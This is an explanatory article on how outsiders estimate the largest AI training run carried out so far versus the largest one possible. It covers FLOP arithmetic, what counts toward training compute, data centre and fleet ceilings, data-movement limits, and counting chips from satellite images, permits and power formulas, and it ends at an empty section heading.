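# Feasible versus completed: how to tell whether the largest possible AI training run has been carried out

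## What a training run is and when it counts as carried out

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT begins as a very large set of random numbers called parameters. A training run is the long computation that adjusts those parameters until the model can write, calculate or program usefully. Developers do the largest runs on many thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months, and they seldom publish how much computation a run took. The hardware is easier to observe, since data centres show up in satellite images and building permits. Outsiders can therefore estimate how large a run somebody could do much more easily than they can find out how large a run anybody has done.

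The two quantities are currently far apart. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, named Grok 4 as the largest known training run in a summary file online on 22 September 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) had released Grok 4 more than a year earlier, in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5e26 FLOP (5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations) and about 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In theory, Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in 164 hours, just under a week.

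The gap is more surprising given Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the record would have risen from its July 2025 level to roughly 4e27 FLOP by November 2026. Someone may have trained a model on that scale and kept the figure private, or the new chips may mostly be used to serve customers and run experiments. The summary file may also have been out of date. It still listed a site with the capacity of 700,000 H100s as the largest data centre, although Colossus 2 has more than twice that capacity, so its line on Grok 4 may be old too.

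### The arithmetic of a run

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training consists almost entirely of such operations, and training compute is the total number used to train one model. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, but press reports confuse them often enough that it is worth checking which one is meant.

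The chips that do this work, known as accelerators, run faster when they store each number in fewer bits. An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and about half as many on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calculates a chip's capacity in H100-equivalents by dividing its 8-bit speed by the H100's.

Precision again makes no difference when a run's operations are counted. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers. So does the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore nearly double its FLOP total on the same chips in the same time, whether or not the model benefits twice as much.

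The equation on which nearly everything else depends has four factors. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give it in this form, apart from the wording:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the run turns into useful operations. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs.

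The same guide applies the equation to iGPT-L, one version of OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic, at which the V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1e21 FLOP. OpenAI reported the product of chip count and time, but the utilisation is a guess, and the peak speed depends on another guess about precision. Because the factors are multiplied, an error in any of them changes the total by the same proportion. If the true utilisation was 45%, for example, the run used 50% more compute than estimated.

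At equal utilisation, a thousand chips running for a hundred days perform as many FLOP in total as a hundred thousand chips running for one day. The size of a data centre therefore determines how fast its owner can accumulate FLOP, but not how many of them go into any one model.

### What goes into the total

Training has stages, and people disagree about which ones to include in the total. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the product of this stage a base model and the later refinements post-training. The most expensive of these refinements is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it based on how well it scores. A computer can often score mathematics and programming tasks, so developers can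 run the process at great length.

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so it hardly mattered how the rest was counted. Later stages now take a larger share. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, and Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for this kind of reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That rate cannot last long, but reinforcement learning could catch up with pre-training before the growth slows.

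Reinforcement learning also raises the question of whether to count the compute a model uses to produce the attempts it is trained on. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, considers AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4e13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 1e11. Leaving out the search would make the compute count more than 500 times smaller. The study includes it, on the grounds that the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would have been of little use for training another model.

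By the same reasoning, they leave out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, meaning training material written by another model, since a developer can reuse that data elsewhere. Epoch AI also leaves this compute out of its totals. It can be a large amount. In the extreme case of Microsoft's phi-4, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

Epoch AI adds the compute of a base model to the total of any model a developer builds on it. This makes sense if the aim is to know what went into a model, but adding up the totals of two models built on the same base counts the base's compute twice. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions because nothing from them enters the final model. It also excludes calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

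A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a developer pre-trained a base model last year with 4e26 FLOP. This year it starts pre-training a successor but stops midway, after 2e26 FLOP. It returns to the old base model, uses 0.6e26 FLOP to have another model write practice material for it, trains it with reinforcement learning for a further 1e26 FLOP, and releases the result.

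| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| This year's reinforcement learning only | 1.0e26 |
| Pre-training of the base model only | 4.0e26 |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 5.0e26 |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 5.6e26 |
| The same, plus the abandoned run | 7.6e26 |

Every row is a defensible estimate of how much compute the developer used, and the highest is more than seven times the lowest. Epoch AI's method gives 5.0e26, but the largest single stretch of computation in the example was the pre-training, at 4e26, and the rest came a year later. This matters when comparing the total with a ceiling, because a ceiling from the equation above normally describes one uninterrupted stretch on one set of chips. Erben and colleagues warn that the idea of a discrete training run is becoming ambiguous as developers train in many stages or more or less continuously. The idea remains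 usable for now, provided both sides of a comparison include the same things.

### From possible to publicly confirmed

A training run of a given size can be possible, planned, begun, finished or publicly confirmed. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these states as evidence for another.

A run is possible when the chips, power and technique for it exist. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do around 70 runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train. At Epoch AI's figure of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, the same compute would allow one run of about 1.5e27 FLOP, or three times the size of Grok 4's. So the hardware for a new record existed by December 2025, but that doesn't show that anyone with access to it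 wanted to use it for a three-month run.

A plan is a decision to commit that hardware. Erben and colleagues judge that a developer typically knows the size of its final pre-training run with reasonable certainty one to three weeks before the start. Few such plans become public in any detail. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that developers disclose the expected start date, end date and FLOP of a frontier run in advance, to the public or to trusted parties such as governments. These figures would still be only expectations, because a developer can postpone, shrink or drop the run.

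Even after a run has begun, the reported compute figure may be the planned total rather than the compute used so far. In its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2e25 FLOP, but noted that the model was still in training and the estimate was preliminary. By then, Meta had already used Behemoth as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models, which learned to imitate its outputs. A very large run can therefore influence products even if no finished model is ever released.

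A run is finished when the developer stops adjusting the parameters and keeps the result. A run with several stages could be called finished at several points, so Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify regulators when training is complete and again when the model is final. The definition doesn't require release, so a company that finishes a model and keeps it for internal use has still carried out the run.

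Public confirmation is the only state that outsiders can observe directly, and it comes in three grades. The best is a figure from the developer, such as Inflection AI's statement in its announcement of Inflection-2 that training took 1e25 FLOP. Such a figure still depends on the developer's honesty and its choice of what to count, but outsiders don't have to estimate the inputs.

The next kind of evidence is an outside estimate based on inputs that the developer has disclosed. Meta published the chip-hours and the amount of training data for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model. Epoch AI estimates 7.7e23 FLOP from the chip-hours at 40% utilisation, and 8.4e23 FLOP from the model's size and data. The two estimates differ by less than 10%, and an estimate of this quality is nearly as good as an announcement.

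The weakest grade of evidence is an inference from indirect signs, such as test scores, statements about cost, or the hardware a company is thought to have. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6e25 FLOP by comparing its scores with those of models whose compute is public. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range of the errors extended to a factor of 5. Epoch AI's list gives no number for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only a judgement that each probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP.

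Grok 4, the record holder, falls somewhere between the last two grades. Epoch AI had no figure from xAI, so it started from what it knew about the training of the previous model, Grok-3, and assumed how far xAI had scaled it up. It based that assumption on the company's public statements, which it describes as "often vague".

### Why the true maximum lies in between

The largest known training run is a lower bound on the largest run anyone has carried out. The true maximum is probably higher, because the list of known runs is incomplete. Epoch AI counts publicly announced, notable models whose compute it can estimate, and notes that these are a subset of all models. Its wider database has training-compute figures for only 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%. The gaps matter more because they include several of the leading developers' most capable models, which is where one would look for a record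 run.

The largest training run carried out so far cannot have used more operations than the available chips could perform at the highest achievable utilisation in the longest plausible time. If the published figures were exact and this compute ceiling used generous enough assumptions, the size of that run would be at least the largest published figure and at most the ceiling.

Both bounds are uncertain. The lower bound relies on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so if that estimate is too high, the bound is too. Even for the entries it is most confident in, Epoch AI gives a 90% range of a factor of three either way, which around 5e26 FLOP would run from about 1.7e26 to 1.5e27. The upper bound depends on the assumed number of sites and length of the run. It is lower for one site than for several working together, and half as high for 100 days as for 200.

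A 100-day run that finished on 5 November 2026 had to start in late July, on the chips that were running then and in the weeks after. Because capacity has grown so fast, the largest run anyone can have finished by a given day is considerably smaller than the largest run someone could start that day. Most headline comparisons between data centres and past models, including the one with Colossus 2 above, use the largest run that could be started.

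## How the largest possible training run is calculated

The size of the largest possible training run depends on whether it can use the chips in one data centre, every chip a developer owns or rents, or all the world's AI chips. Each larger group can do more training in a given time. Communication between chips also limits the size of a run. Chips that work on one model have to exchange results constantly, and in a large enough run the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic.

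### Ceilings from chip counts

The calculations below use the same assumptions throughout, so that only the number of chips differs. Each H100-equivalent has a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP/s, which is an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is 35%, towards the low end of the usual range for large runs. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, since developers rarely train one model for longer than some months. One H100-equivalent then contributes about 3e21 FLOP:

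$$9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.35 \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 3.0\times10^{21}$$

The chip counts are estimates, and a later section explains how Epoch AI arrives at them. The table below uses Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for Colossus 2 as the count for a single site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the largest fleet of any developer at the end of 2025, with 1.743 million H100-equivalents, narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind with 1.583 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google as a whole owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents on the same date, far more than its AI lab used, and that all the AI chips sold worldwide amounted to roughly 20 million.

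| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | Date of the count | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site (Colossus 2) | 1.5 million | November 2026 | 4.5e27 | 9 |
| One developer's fleet (OpenAI) | 1.74 million | December 2025 | 5.2e27 | 10 |
| One company's own chips (Google) | 5 million | December 2025 | 1.5e28 | 30 |
| All AI chips sold worldwide | 20 million | December 2025 | 6.0e28 | 120 |

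A single site looks almost as large as the best-supplied developer's whole fleet because the fleet figure is eleven months older. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power over the year. If OpenAI did so at a steady pace, it had just under 4 million H100-equivalents in late July, when a 100-day run ending on 5 November had to start. Its ceiling for that run would be about 1.2e28 FLOP, more than twice the figure in the table. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's fleet in December is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, which gives ceilings between 3.7e27 and 6.5e27 FLOP.

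The world figure needs one correction downward and one upward. It counts chips sold, and chips take time to reach a data centre and start running. Epoch AI estimates that, with a delay of one or two quarters, 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, enough for 3.6e28 to 4.8e28 FLOP in 100 days. But sales have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* records that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025. If the world total doubles or triples during 2026, it will reach 40 to 60 million by the end of the year, and the largest possible training run will be between 1.2e29 and 1.8e29 FLOP.

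Other reasonable assumptions would change every row by the same factor. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would nearly double the figures, as would a run of 200 days. The method can be checked against Lee's calculation for Fairwater Atlanta. The site had about 370,000 H100-equivalents at the time, according to Epoch AI, so the method used here gives 1.1e27 FLOP, while Lee's count of GPT-4-sized runs implies about 1.5e27. Both calculations use 16-bit speeds and a similar length of run, so Lee's result implies a utilisation of about 50%. Even with the right chip count, a ceiling calculated this way is therefore accurate only to within about a factor of two.

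The one-site figure also treats the whole site as a single machine. A data centre in Epoch AI's list may be several buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart, which "may or may not be networked together". A developer would have to link any that aren't connected before using all of them to train one model.

### Time at full size

The largest run a growing site could have finished by now is the sum of its capacity on each day.

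Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the site's capacity as 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, 556,000 on 6 April 2026 and 1,112,000 on 15 June. If capacity arrived on the dates when Epoch AI observed it, a 100-day run that ended on 15 June could have used 278,000 H100-equivalents for its first 30 days and 556,000 for the remaining 70, a total of 1.4e27 FLOP. Multiplying the 15 June capacity by 100 days gives 3.3e27 FLOP, more than twice as much, but that larger run could not have finished before late September.

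It is unclear when, or whether, the site grew from 1.1 to 1.5 million. Epoch AI's August page lists 946 megawatts of IT power (the power drawn by the computing equipment alone), and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which Epoch AI published in November, lists about the same figure. Epoch AI may therefore have revised its estimate of the same chips instead of finding new ones. In that case the site had its full capacity from mid-June, and somebody could have completed a run of 4.5e27 FLOP there by the end of September. If the extra chips are new, the ceiling for a run that ended in early November is between 3.3e27 and 4.5e27 FLOP. Either way, the run would have needed the whole site, which SpaceXAI shares with Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

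The same correction applies to the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it grows by nearly 40% in 100 days, so the largest site at the start of a 100-day run ending today was, on average, more than a quarter smaller than the largest site today.

### When more chips stop helping

So far the calculation has treated a million chips as a million times as useful as one. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) examined how many chips a training run can use before that stops being true. An experiment would have required millions of chips, so they built a mathematical model of a training run and used it to search for the most efficient way to divide the work among the chips.

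Developers can divide the work of training among chips in four ways. Different chips can process different pieces of text, hold different layers of the model, or each do part of the same multiplication. In models built from many specialised sub-networks, called experts, different chips can also hold different experts. Large runs combine these methods. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the developers of Falcon-180B split the text 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the multiplications 8 ways, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Each method requires chips to send results to one another, and they have to send more as the work is divided more finely.

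Small pieces of work are also inefficient within a chip. To multiply two square tables of numbers with *d* rows each, a chip performs about 2*d*³ operations but moves only about 3*d*² numbers into and out of memory. If *d* halves, the arithmetic shrinks to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. Below some size, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

As training runs get larger, developers have to divide the work into smaller pieces for each chip. Under a widely used rule called Chinchilla scaling, a model makes the best use of compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with ten times as many parameters then needs ten times as much text and about a hundred times as much compute. But the model processes its training text in batches, updating its parameters after each one, and the work in one batch grows only about tenfold. To finish in the same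 three months, the developer has to spread that work over a hundred times as many chips, so each chip does about a tenth as much work per batch.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that, for a three-month run with 2024 technology, utilisation begins to fall above about 1e28 FLOP, and the run becomes infeasible even at low utilisation above about 1e31 FLOP. Epoch AI's own summary of the work gives 2e28 and 2e31, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

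The upper limit comes from latency, the minimum time a message takes however little it contains. Epoch AI gives a simplified derivation. A model with *N* parameters trains on 20*N* tokens, so with batches of *B* tokens it needs 20*N*/*B* updates. These have to happen one after another, because each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. For each update, the calculation passes through all the layers in order, forwards and then backwards. With two multiplications per layer, that makes four exchanges between chips for every layer. If *L* is the number of layers, *τ* the delay in one exchange and *T* the length of the run, the updates fit into the available time only if

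$$\frac{20N}{B} \times 4L\tau \leq T, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad N \leq \frac{TB}{80L\tau}$$

If the delay is 9 microseconds, the model has 120 layers, each batch contains 4 million tokens and the run lasts three months, the largest model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2e31 FLOP to train. The run consists of roughly two billion updates of about four milliseconds each. Adding chips can't shorten the run, because at this scale the chips are waiting for one another.

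In the formula, compute grows with the square of *N*, so doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers would quadruple the limit. Increasing the batch size is the more promising option. Beyond the critical batch size, extra text in a batch improves the update very little, but nobody outside the leading developers knows well how this threshold changes as models grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the cube root of the number of parameters. Another 2024 study, by Zhang and colleagues, found that it rises faster, roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Epoch AI calculates that, if this is right, utilisation starts to fall around 3e30 FLOP instead of 2e28. Models with fewer layers might help too, though little published research shows how much quality they would lose.

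Better hardware offers less room to raise the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that specialised high-bandwidth links already on sale in 2024 would keep utilisation high up to about 1e30 FLOP, but that hardware improvements in general may raise the limit by no more than two orders of magnitude. Latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant property of AI hardware since 2017. The H100 reaches its efficient limit at a smaller training run than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic sped up more than its memory and network did.

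Their model leaves out several smaller operations and assumes an ideal division of work, so real runs would probably lose efficiency earlier than it predicts. A developer could get around the limits by training a large model on too little text, which wastes compute, or by accepting a longer run, which risks producing a model that is obsolete by the time it is released.

The ceilings for Colossus 2 and OpenAI's 2025 fleet still hold because they are below 1e28 FLOP. The world ceiling of 6e28 FLOP is above that point, so a single three-month run on all the world's chips might not reach 35% utilisation without better links or larger batches. Single sites may soon reach 1e28 FLOP too. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would allow 1.1e28 FLOP in 100 days.

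### Training across several sites

A ceiling calculated from a developer's whole fleet of chips is realistic only if the fleet's sites can train one model together. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips from several cloud companies, and neither has all its chips at one site. Training across sites also lets a developer draw power from several electricity grids when no single grid can supply enough.

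The most practical way to share the work is to give each site part of every batch. Each site then computes gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change, and the sites need to exchange these only once per batch. Chips that share a multiplication, by contrast, have to exchange results after almost every step.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how far the delay in sending data between distant data centres would limit a training run. It imagined data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre around the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and one exchange of gradients takes two circuits, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would therefore have time for about 240 million exchanges. With batches of 60 million tokens, rumoured to be the largest that OpenAI used for GPT-4, the run could reach 6e31 FLOP, far above any limit set by the supply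 of chips.

The volume of data is a tighter constraint. A model with 16 trillion parameters produces 16 trillion gradients per batch. Exchanging them once through a single network switch of the best kind then available, which carries 51.2 trillion bits per second, would take about 5 seconds. That limits a 300-day run to about 3e28 FLOP and a 100-day run to about 1e28. Even a single switch would have been enough for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, and a developer can install many in parallel. Epoch AI expected connections of 4 to 20 quadrillion bits per second between sites by 2030, enough for 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, and judged the cost modest. The chips for a run of that size would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while a 6,000-kilometre Atlantic cable that carries 200 trillion bits per second cost $165 million.

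Developers have begun to train models across several data centres, but practice lags behind these calculations. Google stated in its technical report that it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in multiple data centres, though Epoch AI notes that it is unclear how many sites took part and how far apart they were. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, called xAI's Colossus 1 the largest fully operational single cluster, but described Google as the "master of multi-datacenter-training". This expert judgement supports treating several sites as one machine in Google's case, but it doesn't include a measured utilisation. For a developer without Google's experience, the fleet ceiling is less certain than the one-site ceiling, because the 35% utilisation assumed in the calculation might not hold across several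 sites.

Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across multiple sites than pre-training. Chips that only generate attempts at tasks need a recent copy of the model, but they don't have to take part in every exchange of gradients. A developer that devotes much of its compute to reinforcement learning could therefore use distant sites with slower connections.

### The forecast for 2030

Chip counts describe the present or the recent past. In the best-known attempt to calculate a future ceiling, Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. It separately estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow, assuming that runs would last two to nine months. The ranges in the table are 80% confidence intervals.

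| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30–1e32 |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on the size of training runs. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Training that model took 16,000 H100s and about 27 megawatts, including cooling. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by then, developers to double the efficiency again by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would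 reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 6 gigawatts.

To see whether one company could obtain enough power for the trend to continue, Epoch AI projected that the capacity of American data centres would grow from 40 gigawatts in 2024 to 90 in 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that and devote 80% of its share to training. That would give it 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the trend requires.

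Two late stages of production limited the supply of chips: the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and the manufacture of that memory. Epoch AI expected the output of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year and assumed a single developer would get between 10% and 40% of the supply. Its central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents available for training, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

The data constraint is the least certain. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times as much as the largest known training sets. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model trained on 30 times the text would have 30 times the parameters and need 900 times the compute, or about 8e28 FLOP. Images and video might each add about as much material as text. Including them makes the result depend on how many tokens each image counts as. Epoch AI considered values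 from 2 to 290. It left out synthetic data, so the upper end could be higher.

Latency sets the highest limit on the size of a training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this limit at about 1e31 FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range. Epoch's headline figure of 2e29 FLOP is far below that limit but well above the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to start falling, so the forecast depends on larger batches or better links.

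Two years on, several of the forecast's inputs are out of date. The power available at single sites has grown faster than forecast. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, which reached the bottom of the range for 2030 about three years early. Construction has also sped up. Epoch AI once expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, and now projects it for January 2028. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the power that AI computing draws worldwide at tens of gigawatts. The forecast had power for American AI data centres rising from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 by 2030.

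The chip inputs have proved more accurate. If the number of chips grows by 30% to 100% a year and new chips get 44% faster each year, as Epoch AI assumed, new computing capacity grows between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that it has actually grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Energy efficiency has also improved by roughly what Epoch AI projected for two years. The forecast implied about 1,400 watts of IT power per H100, and Colossus 2 needed about 850 watts per H100-equivalent on the August figures.

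Epoch AI's assumption that training runs would grow 20% longer each year now looks too generous. Its example of a 5-gigawatt site that reaches 2e29 FLOP requires more than 300 days of training. In 100 days, the same site would reach only 7e28 FLOP. Epoch AI later lowered the expected growth in run length to between 10% and 20% a year, and it sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. Run length also strongly affects how many chips are needed. A run of 2e29 FLOP would take 67 million H100-equivalents on the assumptions behind the first table in this section, but only 16 million on Epoch AI's assumptions of a six-month run, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

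Later work has raised the expected scale somewhat. In a paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest individual runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, compared with 6 in the earlier calculation. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of that year will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing, which would be 5e29 FLOP if counted from Grok 4. This projection extrapolates the trend and depends on continued investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, so it doesn't replace the constraint-by-constraint calculation. The newer evidence makes 2e29 FLOP by 2030 look somewhat more attainable on power and chips than it did in 2024, if developers are willing to train for about half a year.

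### The largest possible run of 2012

Even a correct ceiling can be far above the largest training run that anyone carries out. One example is AlexNet, the image-recognition model that began the current era of AI. Its three creators trained it in 2012 on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards in five to six days. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, asked how large a run somebody could have carried out with the same type of card.

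They entered the card's specifications into the model of data movement described above, guessing a few values such as the network delays. They calculated a run of 1e26 FLOP in three months, at more than 80% of the card's achievable speed. The run would have used 16 million cards, with the text split 1,024 ways, the layers 32 ways and the multiplications 512 ways. At about $300 each, the cards alone would have cost around $5 billion. The run is nearly five times the size of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released eleven years later.

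AlexNet trained on two GTX 580s for six days. At full speed, the cards would have performed about 1.6e18 operations in that time, so the ceiling was at least 60 million times higher than AlexNet's run. Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately set cost aside, and they don't consider whether Nvidia could have supplied 16 million cards. No one in 2012 knew what to train at that scale either, since researchers didn't publish the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, until 2017.

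The largest actual training runs have since come much closer to the technical limit. On 2024 hardware, utilisation begins to fall at 1e28 FLOP, which is only about 20 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

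## Counting the chips in a data centre and in a developer's fleet

The ceilings in the previous section are only as accurate as the chip counts behind them, and most of the people who made those counts have never seen the chips. They estimate the number of chips from things they can observe, such as cooling fans, generator permits, sales revenue and cloud bills, and every estimate requires assumptions about what is inside the building.

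### Satellite images and permits

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI buys high-resolution satellite images, counts the cooling units and the fans on each one, and measures the width of the fans for some types. It has used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. It multiplies this by the number of units, then divides by a small overhead factor, because lights and power supplies give off heat too, to get the site's IT power.

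One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI's method gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Other sites are harder to estimate. The product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI's results were between 77% and 118% of other estimates where it could compare them, but it also used those comparisons to tune its method, so errors at new sites may be larger. It expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated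 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

A series of images also shows when each stage of construction took place, from clearing the land to installing the last cooling unit. But images from above cannot show what chips are in the racks, whether the racks are full, or which company is using them.

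Permits offer a second way to estimate a data centre's power. Most data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, and because these pollute the air, the owner normally needs a permit that lists their number and capacity. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, though the largest AI sites increasingly have fewer. Permit applications can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, which satellite images can't show before construction starts. However, plans can change after a permit application, and Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. Some local governments also don't put their permits online.

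Several weak sources together can give a fairly good estimate. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building, based on evidence such as cooling equipment, chips and direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

### From megawatts to chips

To get from power to chips, outsiders reverse a formula that engineers would use to plan a building. Epoch AI gives it in this form for clusters of AI chips:

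$$\text{facility power} = \text{chip power} \times \text{number of chips} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{facility overhead}$$

Chip power is the manufacturer's specified maximum for the chip alone, which is 700 watts for an H100. Server overhead covers ordinary processors, storage and network equipment. It is a factor of 1.82 for H100 servers, so each H100 accounts for about 1,275 watts. Facility overhead covers cooling and other losses, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts it at around 1.3.

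For its survey of data centres, Epoch AI adds a factor of 1.14 for computing equipment outside the AI servers. That brings the IT power per H100 to 1,453 watts. Anyone who starts from IT power can leave out the facility overhead, so the reversed formula is

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{chip power} \times \text{server overhead} \times 1.14}$$

One megawatt of IT power can therefore supply about 690 H100s, or only about 530 if the megawatt includes cooling. A site's average power consumption is typically 60–80% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI, so using the average in place of capacity would miss between a fifth and two-fifths of the chips.

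SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, Colossus 1, can be used to test the formula because its chip counts are public. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, which belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. H200s need as much power as H100s in Epoch AI's calculations, and each GB200 needs 2,090 watts of IT power, so the formula gives 353 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 340 megawatts. The test shows that the overheads are about right, though it is not fully independent because Epoch AI also used company disclosures for its figure.

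Without the chip list, an estimate based on the same 340 megawatts would be much less certain. The site would have 234,000 H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s, and 412,000 if they were all GB200s, each of which counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. The actual figure is 276,000. When Epoch AI doesn't know the chips at a site, it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. Guessing the wrong chip generation can therefore cause a larger error than mismeasuring the power.

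### Sales, company statements and cloud bills

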